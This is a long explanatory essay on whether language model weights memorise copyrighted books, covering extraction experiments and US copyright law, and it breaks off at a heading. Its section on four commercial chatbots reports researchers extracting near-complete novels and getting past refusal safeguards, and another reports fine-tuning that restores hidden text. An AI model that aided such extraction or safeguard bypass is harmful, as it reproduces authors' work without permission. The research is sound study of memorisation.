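Tim O'Reilly, whose company publishes technical books, has described a licence negotiation with OpenAI that began on 22 April 2022, when Sam Altman texted him to ask about training GPT-4 on the company's books. When they spoke a few days later, O'Reilly said he could agree only if OpenAI had some way to track the use of the books and pay their authors. By his account, Altman found the idea interesting and promised to get back to him, but never did.

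O'Reilly and two colleagues later tested whether OpenAI had trained on the books anyway. For each of 34 books, they showed a model real paragraphs, each with three reworded versions, and asked it to pick the original. They compared its results on sample passages that anyone could read online with its results on passages behind the company's paywall. A model can sometimes guess correctly without having seen the book, so they also used books published after its training had ended. GPT-3.5, from 2022, recognised some public passages but few private ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, seemed to recognise the private passages better than the public ones.

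This is fair evidence that GPT-4o had trained on paywalled text, though the sample was small and older books may differ from newer ones in ways that make them easier to recognise. It bears on whether OpenAI copied the books, but it is much weaker evidence about what text can be reproduced from the weights, because recognising a paragraph among four is far easier than writing it out from memory, for a student as well as for a model.

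O'Reilly considers the access "a clear violation of our terms of use", but says the test cannot show how OpenAI got the books, and that nearly all of them were in Library Genesis. If OpenAI subscribed to his service and copied the books from it, it agreed to those terms. If it took them from a pirate site, it probably never agreed to them, and O'Reilly's company would have to rely on copyright rather than contract.

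O'Reilly also quotes OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, who compared OpenAI's training to reading a library book and learning from it. In Lehane's view, DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had done something more like putting "a new cover on a library book" and selling it. Lehane's comparison contains both the textbook analogy and its limit. O'Reilly disagrees with the distinction because he thinks ChatGPT can replace the books it learned from much as DeepSeek can replace ChatGPT. His own company uses AI to produce answers from its authors' books and pays those authors royalties. It can do this because its system looks up the relevant passages and records which ones it used. Tracing an answer to particular books is much harder when a model answers from its weights.

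### Limits in publishers' deals

Publishers that reach a deal can include a limit on verbatim text, as Taylor & Francis said it had. Few publishers disclose the figures, but those in a deal offered by HarperCollins, a general publisher, became public. In November 2024 it asked authors of some older non-fiction books to let an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, train on the books. The licence would last three years and pay $5,000 per book, half of it to the author. The model's outputs would be limited to 200 consecutive words "and/or" 5% of a book's text.

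In a textbook of 240,000 words, a 5% limit allows 12,000 words, which could be a whole chapter, whereas a 200-word limit allows about half a page. A publisher would want both limits to apply, but they restrict only what the model outputs. A company could comply by filtering answers, as Anthropic did with Claude, even if the model's weights contained the entire book.

A licence with an end date also needs to cover the weights. When the three years are over, the company can delete its files of the book, but it cannot easily remove the book's influence from a model without retraining it. The parties could agree that the company may keep using models it has already trained, or that it must retire them, as under the Montreal Data License's right to benchmark. If the contract does not cover this, the publisher would have to show that the book is still in the weights and argue that they are a copy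 the company no longer has permission to keep.

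## How weights can store a text

A model's weights sometimes produce next-token probabilities that are enough to reproduce a chapter of a textbook, even though the publisher cannot find the text by reading the weights.

### The probability of a passage

Suppose someone gives the chemistry model the opening of chapter four and wants to know how likely it is to continue with the next 50 tokens exactly as the author wrote them. The software has to pick the right token 50 times in a row, so the probability of the passage is the product of 50 probabilities:

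P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prompt and the first token, and so on. The product of 50 such probabilities is about 60% if each is 0.99, about 0.5% if each is 0.90, and about one in a quadrillion if each is 0.50.

A good model can often predict the next word with near certainty, such as "of" after "in spite". But an ordinary paragraph has many places where the author could have continued in a dozen ways, and each one lowers the probability that the model will reproduce the whole paragraph. Roughly speaking, a model has memorised a passage when, even in those places, it gives the author's next token a much higher probability than any alternative.

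*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) gives the example of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957 to show that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. After "Colorless", Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B gave "green" a probability of 0.2 and "red" or "blue" only 0.003, and it gave each of the last three words more than 0.9. Nothing about ideas suggests that they sleep, so the model had almost certainly learned the sentence itself. This is an easy case, though, because linguists have quoted the sentence for decades.

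### Greedy decoding and random sampling

Whether a passage appears in the output also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. If the author's token has a probability of 0.6 at each of the 50 steps, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, whereas random sampling would reproduce it about once in 120 billion tries.

Random sampling can also succeed where greedy decoding fails. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the open-weight model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding got the next 36 tokens right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the software picked the wrong one and the text diverged from the original. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step reproduced the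 whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time. Once the 37th token was correct, every later token of the original was again the most likely one.

With random sampling, a user who fails once can try again. If each try has a probability p of producing the passage, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that every try fails. Take a passage with a 0.1% chance per try, the minimum that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, accept as extraction. A thousand tries give a 63% chance of seeing it, and about 3,000 give a 95% chance. For the passage with a 60% chance per try, four tries are enough to pass 95%. Few people would type the same prompt 3,000 times, but a short program could.

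Researchers who can see the model's probabilities can calculate its chance of reproducing a passage without repeated tries. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens.

This method can detect passages that nobody will ever see in an output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some passages from books even though the chance of producing them was about 10⁻²¹ per try. That chance was still higher than for any passage in a comparable book written after the model's training. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of seeing such a passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second.

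### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, wrote a definition of memorisation for lawyers. It has four parts. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can:

1. reconstruct from the model
2. an exact or nearly exact copy
3. of a substantial part
4. of that particular piece.

The first condition is very broad because it covers any method of getting the text out of the model, including methods nobody has invented yet. A chemistry model that explains acids in new words does not meet the second condition, and one that can complete only a six-word phrase from the textbook probably does not meet the third. The fourth excludes a new paragraph in the author's style, however convincing.

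Regurgitation happens when a model outputs a nearly exact copy of training data, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that a user causes on purpose. If a student asks a chatbot about acids and gets a page of chapter four, the model has regurgitated the page. The publisher's expert extracts the chapter by typing in its start to test whether the model will produce the rest, and getting it.

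Both happen when someone uses the model, whereas memorisation happens during training, so a memorised page may never reach a user. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, imperfectly, to Google Books, which has images of every page of the books it scanned but permanently withholds one page in ten from people searching them.

They also argue that successful extraction proves memorisation, since a text that comes out of a model must have been encoded in its weights: "There is nowhere else it could be." One objection, also raised in the programmers' argument over GPL code, is that the text could have come from the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point about the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, joking that with precise enough instructions for measuring a toothpick, one could find the day's lead article in it.

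Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that such instructions would already have to contain the article, but the Times's lawyers gave the model only part of an article and got back hundreds of words that were not in the prompt. This seems right, and it suggests that extraction is generally better evidence of memorisation when a short prompt produces a long passage.

A model may also produce a text because the text is predictable. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. To measure this effect, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested the model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, the model got the next ten exactly right for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8%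 of the new ones, which it could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good guessing. When they required 50 correct tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and almost zero for the new ones. A 50-token match is usually strong evidence of memorisation, unlike a ten-token match, which is weak evidence on its own.

### Training as compression

Computer scientists often describe training as compression, meaning that a model trained to predict text can be used to encode text in fewer bits (0s and 1s), not that the weights are a ZIP file of the training data. Suppose two offices have identical copies of the chemistry model, and one wants to send chapter four to the other in as few bits as possible. Both can run the model on the text sent so far, so the sender only has to indicate which token comes next. The sender can use short codes for tokens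 to which the model assigns a high probability and long codes for the others.

With the best possible code, a token of probability p takes −log₂ p bits on average. That is one bit at a probability of 0.5, about 0.15 bits at 0.90 and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. A 50-token passage therefore takes 50 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, but less than one bit at 0.99. If the model has memorised chapter four, the sender transmits almost nothing, because the other office already has the chapter in its copy of the weights.

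Training makes the correct next tokens more likely, which is the same as making these codes shorter. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard compression program gzip. But the person receiving the file also needs the model, which brought the total to 1,408.9%, or about 14 times the original size.

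A model that is good at finding regularities can compress a file well even if it has never seen that file, so good compression does not show that a model contains the text it compresses. Delétang and colleagues also found that Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of photographs better than PNG, a format designed for images.

Franceschelli and colleagues make the stronger claim that the weights are a compressed version of the training set, with training as the compression program and the prompt as a key for unpacking the contents. They think someone could, at least in principle, decompress the individual works too. This is a fair description of memorised passages, but most training text leaves too little in the weights for anyone to recover its wording.

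In 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", as Lemley and Cooper recount. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. The comparison works for the average web page, since a model may keep the gist and lose the wording, but not for memorised passages, which come out word for word or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore add that some parts of the JPEG are much less blurry than others. A publisher can infer very little about whether a model has memorised a particular chapter from how closely it reproduces text on average.

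### How much fits in the weights

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise by training small ones on random tokens. Random text contains no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Identifying one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contained 704 bits of information. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger datasets and measured how many bits it saved when they used it to compress the data. The total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights could store the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences.

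At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could memorise 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. Llama 3 70B trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. Even compressed as well as Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia, the text would take up more than five terabytes, about 170 times what the weights could hold. If the model divided its capacity equally across the text, a passage of 50 tokens would get less than one bit, but storing the passage would take around 140 bits.

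But a model does not divide its capacity equally among its training texts, and books are small. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so 31 gigabytes could hold more than 110,000 novels of that length uncompressed. A 240,000-word chemistry textbook would take up about 0.005% of the space. The weights therefore have room for any particular book in the training set, though not for the whole set.

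The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain for commercial models because it comes from an experiment on much smaller ones. Those models had at most 20 million weights, 3,500 times fewer than Llama 3 70B, and they trained for a million steps with nothing to learn except the text. A commercial model also has to use its weights for grammar, chemistry and whatever else its customers need. Lemley and Cooper warn that people can easily mistake the figure for a general fact about language models.

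Other experiments have given different answers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found a capacity of about two bits per parameter when models saw each fact 1,000 times, but only one bit when they saw it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues think such estimates are too low because researchers stopped training too early and did not tune the training settings well enough. They trained very small models on up to 49,920 made-up facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. Nobody knows whether that holds for large models and ordinary prose.

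The conclusion about books does not depend on the exact figure. At one bit per parameter, a model with 70 billion weights would have room for more than 30,000 copies of *The Great Gatsby*. The weights of such a model usually take up 140 gigabytes on disk, which could not hold five terabytes of training text even if every bit were used to store it.

### Why models memorise some passages and not others

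The best-known cause of memorisation is repetition. Different books continue a short phrase such as "There are few" in different ways, so training on them adjusts the weights towards different predictions. But 50 tokens of *Pride and Prejudice* usually have only one continuation in the training data, and training on each copy of the novel makes the model more likely to predict it. A model is therefore much more likely to memorise a page of the chemistry textbook that thousands of websites quote than a page that appears only in the book.

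Morris and colleagues also trained models on real, carefully deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the models could complete fewer of its passages, until they did no better than on passages they had never seen. At that point, all the apparent extraction came from predictable text. This is good evidence that a model with a large training set will not memorise a typical passage it sees only rarely. It offers little reassurance about popular books, whose text may appear in the data many times.

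Morris and colleagues found that larger models memorised more of the same text, and that a model of a given size memorised less of each passage as its training set grew. Tests that rely on greedy decoding may miss much of this memorisation. Hayes and colleagues found that such tests underestimate extraction most for larger models and for passages that appear many times.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates, training a smaller model or showing it the data fewer times, though the last two may also make the model less useful. But nobody can reliably predict which works a model will memorise. Experiments on books have found that a model can reproduce one novel almost in full but nothing recognisable from the text of another in its training data. Lemley and Cooper mention estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but these are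 averages that depend heavily on the model, the data and the extraction method.

### Why nobody can find the passage in the weights

If chapter four is in an ordinary text file, an engineer can find the exact 0s and 1s that represent it and delete them. Engineers generally can't do this with a model. Training slightly adjusts a vast number of weights for each batch of text, and the weights that help predict the next word of chapter four also help predict many other passages and may help the model write about cooking. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build the models typically don't know where a particular piece of information is, so AI companies are not hiding the answer.

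Researchers therefore have to look for memorised text indirectly, by testing what a model outputs or how probable it makes a passage. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to detecting ultraviolet light, which people can't see but can measure with an instrument. These tests work better for showing that a text is in the weights than for showing that it isn't. A longer prompt may bring out a passage that a shorter one did not, and new techniques keep finding memorised text that older ones missed. If the publisher's expert fails to extract chapter four, the model may not have memorised it, or the expert may have used the wrong prompt.

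Adi Haviv and colleagues, whose argument Lemley and Cooper discuss, think that extraction is too indirect to show that a text is in the model, because the result depends too much on the prompt and on what the tester already knows. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may contain information about what the person saw, but separate software has to infer a recognisable picture from it.

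Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no such separate system, because the model under test produces the text itself. This is convincing when the first sentence of a book is enough to produce the next hundred pages. It is less convincing when the tester has to supply 50 tokens of the original to get each new 50, since that requires a copy of the book. Even then, the new tokens were not in the prompt, and if they are too unusual to guess, the model must have learned them in training.

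## What has been reconstructed from real models

The amount of text recovered in experiments on real models ranges from none to a whole novel. It depends on the book, the model and how much of the book the tester supplies.

The first experiments tested whether extraction was possible. In 2021 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model could output training text word for word. They later found that this happened more with larger models and with text that appeared many times in the training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to hold conversations and not to continue documents. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest passage from the ChatGPT experiment was slightly over 4,000 characters, about two pages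 of a paperback. Most studies from this period reported averages over large samples of text, so a publisher could learn very little from them about a particular book.

### Two hundred books and fourteen open-weight models

The most detailed evidence on individual books comes from the 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues, who tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated library that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half of the books at random and chose the other half to include famous books, obscure ones and works by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey*.

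For each book, they took a stretch of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the test, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and measured how much of the book the extracted continuations covered.

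Less than 2% of most books could be extracted, even from Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model in the study. On average, it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. But some books could be extracted almost completely. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey*. All three models were trained on both books. The percentages show how much of each book lies in continuations that the model would produce with a probability of at least 1%, 10% or 50%.

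| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

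Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised essentially all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, apart from an editor's foreword and an appendix in the Books3 copy. For passages covering more than half of the novel, it had at least a 25% chance of producing the real text on each try. Each test began with 50 tokens of the real text, so the model would not necessarily recite the novel from start to finish. Anyone who used this method to copy the book would already need to have at least half of it, and would have no way to tell which of up to 1,000 tries at a passage was right.

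For *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", then kept feeding its own output back to it as the prompt. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several likely continuations at once and always gives the same result. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time.

The model supplied everything else, producing a nearly exact copy of a 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, though "Mum" sometimes became "Mom" and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. These weights fail any sensible version of the reconstruction test for this book. But Cooper and colleagues describe the book as an extreme case that does not represent most of those they tested.

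Other books fell in between. None of the models had memorised much of the play *M. Butterfly* beyond its copyright notice. Prompts of 50 tokens extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, but prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%. A low percentage with short prompts is therefore poor evidence that a book is missing from the weights.

The researchers also checked whether good guessing could explain the results. They ran the same tests on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and tested the Llama models on books published after those models' training had ended. These tests extracted almost nothing except copyright notices and famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, which probably appeared elsewhere in the training data.

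### Weakly memorised and slightly altered text

Some memorised passages are too improbable for anyone to extract in practice. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between memorised and extractable text for four books. They counted a passage as memorised if Llama 3.1 gave it a higher probability than anything original in a newer book by the same author that the model had not trained on.

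By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 tries. Publishers and developers could therefore cite very different figures for the same weights.

The share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the model had memorised only a single passage of *Killer Instinct*. Coates was a plaintiff in *Kadrey*, where Meta's expert reported a 50-word ceiling. The figure for his book is compatible with that ceiling because Cooper and colleagues looked for pieces of only 50 tokens, but it is still higher than the tests in that case suggested.

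Exact matching also misses copies that any reader would recognise, since a stray space after a dash makes a match fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five token edits. With Llama 2 70B, this added 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* to those that exact matching had found. Under the sampling method used, the model had no chance of producing 1,289 of them exactly but would produce slightly altered versions.

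They also tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. They extracted 0.61% of the passages when they took only the model's most likely answer and required an exact match. Accounting for random sampling raised this to 1.42%, and also allowing small differences raised it to 2.57%. The last figure is a lower bound because the method can miss some altered copies. Rates for articles written after the model's training stayed close to zero.

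Most of the books that researchers have reported in detail are novels, so the Wikipedia result is useful for thinking about textbooks. An encyclopaedia article explains facts in plain prose, like the chemistry textbook, and the researchers could extract only about one passage in 40. But that figure is an average over thousands of articles, and a textbook that many websites have copied could be as much of an exception as *Harry Potter* is among novels.

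### Four commercial systems

The models in these experiments continue whatever text they receive. Companies train commercial chatbots to answer questions and refuse some requests, and often add filters that block copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four commercial systems. They tried thirteen novels, most of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily.

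They gave each system the beginning of a book, usually the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying more text from the book. They scored the output by how much of the book it contained in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

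| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests | Response to the first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Complied after the researchers bypassed safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | Complied |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | Complied |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Complied after the researchers bypassed safeguards |

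GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The 4% it reproduced still amounts to about 3,200 words, and the refusal does not show that the later chapters are missing from its weights. When the researchers started again from later chapters of various books, they sometimes got text that had not come out before.

The table does not rank the four systems by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. They chose the settings for Gemini by trying several on this same book, and the amount of text recovered varied a lot with the settings.

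Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main exception, producing over 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* as well as *Harry Potter*. None of the four systems got past the first step with *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance novel, or with a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained.

A small percentage of a long book can also be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced none of it but wrote its own version of the opening with the same characters and events. Such a passage might raise separate copyright questions, but the reconstruction test would not detect it.

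Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period, though Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot by the end of November. All four systems date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about models released in the second half of 2026, which may have different training data and better filters.

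### Recall after further training

When a chatbot does not recite a book, its weights may not contain the text, or they may contain it but its developer has trained the chatbot not to recite it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) investigated these possibilities by training models further on other books.

The researchers further trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books left out of this further training, 100 times per passage. In one set of tests, they further trained the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors.

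GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 books before further training, but afterwards the longest exact passage from the models was over 460 words. If a model further trained on Murakami's novels can reproduce long passages of *The Hunger Games*, that text was almost certainly in the weights already, because the novels do not contain it.

A test on Llama 3.1 405B shows the same thing more directly, because Meta has published the model's weights from both before and after it was trained to be a chatbot. The earlier version reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words verbatim from books. The chatbot version reproduced far less of the same books, but further training on Murakami's writing brought much of the text back, so the chatbot training had mostly hidden the text rather than removed it.

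The headline claim, that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) calls the method behind it invalid. Cooper, who co-wrote the papers on most of the other experiments with books, wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the criticized paper in court.

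The figure counts any match of five or more words, and Cooper objects that a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can easily match by chance. The summaries may have supplied some of the wording. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a good model may well write a sentence that matches the book without having memorised it. The matches are also scattered through other text from 100 tries at each passage, so nobody could put them in order without a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

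Liu and colleagues' figures largely support the first objection. In the tests on other authors' books, 76.6% of the words they counted as recovered were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of at least 50. They ran a control that compared each book with text the models had written for unrelated books. The average score was 11% in the control and 49% in the tests on other authors' books. But a summary of an unrelated book cannot reveal the wording of the book being tested, so the control does not answer the second objection. A better control would repeat the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

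Cooper accepts that the passages of hundreds of words are genuine extraction, and that further training can bring out text a model memorised earlier. For a few books, matches of more than 50 words covered a large share of the text, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* with GPT-4o and 41.6% of *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari's popular history of humankind, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 81 books is a textbook, but the result for *Sapiens* suggests that factual, explanatory writing can also be memorised if it is popular enough.

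This complicates a common defence, which OpenAI made to the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 when it said that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". A chatbot's refusal to recite books may be weak evidence for that claim, because its weights could still hold the text. A developer can fairly reply that further training changes the weights, so the model that recites the book is no longer the one it released. But the further training did not contain the long passages, so they must have come from the original model.

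### How often ordinary users get such text

The experiments on books were designed to extract memorised text, so they don't measure how often customers get it by accident. The test of GPT-4o before its further training comes closest, because its prompts resemble a request a customer might make, for a passage in a named author's style that follows a given plot. The longest match was 26 words, after 100 tries for every passage in 81 books, which suggests that long copied passages were rare for requests of this kind.

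*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) examines what models repeat from their training data when nobody is trying to extract it. Its examples from Google's Gemini 1.5 models are fragments of about 50 characters, such as "with a lid or cheesecloth secured with a rubber". Many recipe writers have probably used that phrase, so a match this short is weak evidence that a model has memorised a particular text.

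Asking for a book outright produces different results, as tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 showed. But Cooper and colleagues doubt that many people will use models this way, because there are easier ways to pirate a book. They also point out that a small risk per request can matter for a popular product. If a million people each typed the start of a passage that a model completes correctly 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 of them would get the original text.

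Customers who train a model further may unknowingly run a higher risk of publishing copied text. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the summary described. A company that trains a model to write like a particular novelist could therefore publish that novelist's own sentences without having asked for them.

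### Same training data, different results

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter*, while Pythia 12B can reproduce almost none of it, although both were trained on it. Size explains part of the difference because larger models generally memorise more, but models of similar size also differ. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B. Qwen and DeepSeek may have had different training data. However, Meta trained all its Llama models in the study on Books3, and newer versions still typically memorised more of particular books than older ones of about the same size.

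The choice of book matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to reproduce more of the text of books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). They measured this with the disputed five-word matches, but the result fits the contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, and websites probably quote popular books far more often.

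Lemley and Cooper conclude from the research that no single statement about memorisation holds for all AI models. Reconstructability varies by work and by model, so training on a work does not by itself make that work reconstructable. If a publisher learns that a company trained a model on its chemistry textbook, someone still has to test that model with that book to find out whether chapter four can be extracted.

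## Whether reconstructable weights are a copy in law

If an expert extracts chapter four from the company's model, the publisher can argue that the file of weights, and not just the extracted pages, is an unlawful copy of the chapter, much like a pirated PDF. Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite conclusions on arguments of this kind, but American courts had not yet faced one when Lemley and Cooper published their 2026 article. The American debate is therefore mostly between scholars, who start from the definition of "copies" that Congress wrote in 1976.

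### The definition of a copy

The US Copyright Act defines "copies" as material objects in which a work is "fixed by any method now known ..." and from which people can perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate the work, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A printed textbook meets this definition because people can read it directly, and a memory stick holding a PDF of the textbook meets it because they can read the PDF with a computer.

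The Copyright Act's definition of a copy is already close to a reconstruction test. Cooper and Grimmelmann call the definition functional, because an object is a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct enough of the work from it, however the object stores it. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that perforated player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, since they were parts of a machine and nobody was meant to read them by eye. Congress gave composers rights over the rolls the following year, and the current Act's words about machines continue that policy. A developer therefore cannot win just by arguing that nobody can read a textbook by looking at a model's weights.

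The Act also requires fixation, which means the object must hold the work stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". An image projected on a screen does not qualify. Weights can be stored on a disk for years, so they meet the duration requirement. The dispute is over whether they contain chapter four at all, or whether the model generates the chapter from scratch each time someone prompts it.

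Lemley and Cooper have found a drafting flaw in the Copyright Act, which defines a work as "fixed" only if it enters the copy "by or under the authority of the author". Photocopies of a textbook made without that authority are therefore not fixed, and so are not copies. Read literally, the Act makes it impossible to infringe copyright by making a copy. The flaw arose because Congress used the same terms to decide when an author's new work gains protection and when someone else has infringed it.

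Courts have either ignored the flaw or never noticed it, and Lemley and Cooper don't expect anyone to escape liability through it. They conclude that a literal reading of the Act can't settle whether weights are copies, so courts may have to consider its purpose and the policy consequences. That seems right, although the flaw affects only the words about the author's authority. The words about reproducing a work with a machine, which matter most for weights, are fairly clear.

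### The case for treating weights as copies

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law. They compare the model's weights to a PDF or a JPEG, which is also a long list of numbers that people can't read until software decodes it. A single drive can hold the films *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* and be a copy of both, and a lower-resolution version of either film is still a copy.

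Developers can reply that nobody can find chapter four in the weights and delete it, as an engineer could with *Barbie* on the drive. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that this is a real difference, but the Act does not require a copy to be searchable or to keep one work separate from another.

They also don't think it matters that a model produces the text only some of the time. They compare it to a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time but still contains the record. However, they think the probability has to be high enough to rule out coincidence, because a program that picks letters at random could in theory produce *A Tale of Two Cities*.

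A more technical objection comes from section 503 of the Act, which lets courts impound infringing copies and, under a separate heading, the "plates, molds, matrices, masters, tapes, film negatives" and other articles used to make them. A developer could argue that a model, like a mould, produces copies without being one. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a film negative plainly meets the definition of a copy too, and that no court would let someone escape liability by selling negatives of another person's photograph. Even if the objection succeeded, a court that found infringing outputs could still impound the model as an article for making them.

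The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its 2025 report. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Office reasoned that if a model outputs a close copy of its training data and the prompt did not supply it, the data must exist in some form in the weights. The Office added that the content of a file "need not be directly perceivable to constitute a copy", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case for this. Its reports do not bind judges, though a publisher would certainly cite this one.

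Weights can be a copy without infringing copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on who should win the pending lawsuits. If a court wants to protect a developer, they would prefer that it accept that the model is a copy and excuse it under fair use, which is a more flexible test.

### The case against

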